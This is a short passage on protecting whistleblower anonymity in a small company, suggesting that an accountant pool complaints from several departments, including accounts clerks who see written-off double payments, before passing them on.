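Protected reporting is the hardest measure to apply in a small company. With only two reviewers, a manager could easily guess who had written an anonymous complaint about reviews. The accountant should therefore also take reports from other departments and combine them before passing them on. The accounts clerks would be especially useful because they know how often they write off double payments.
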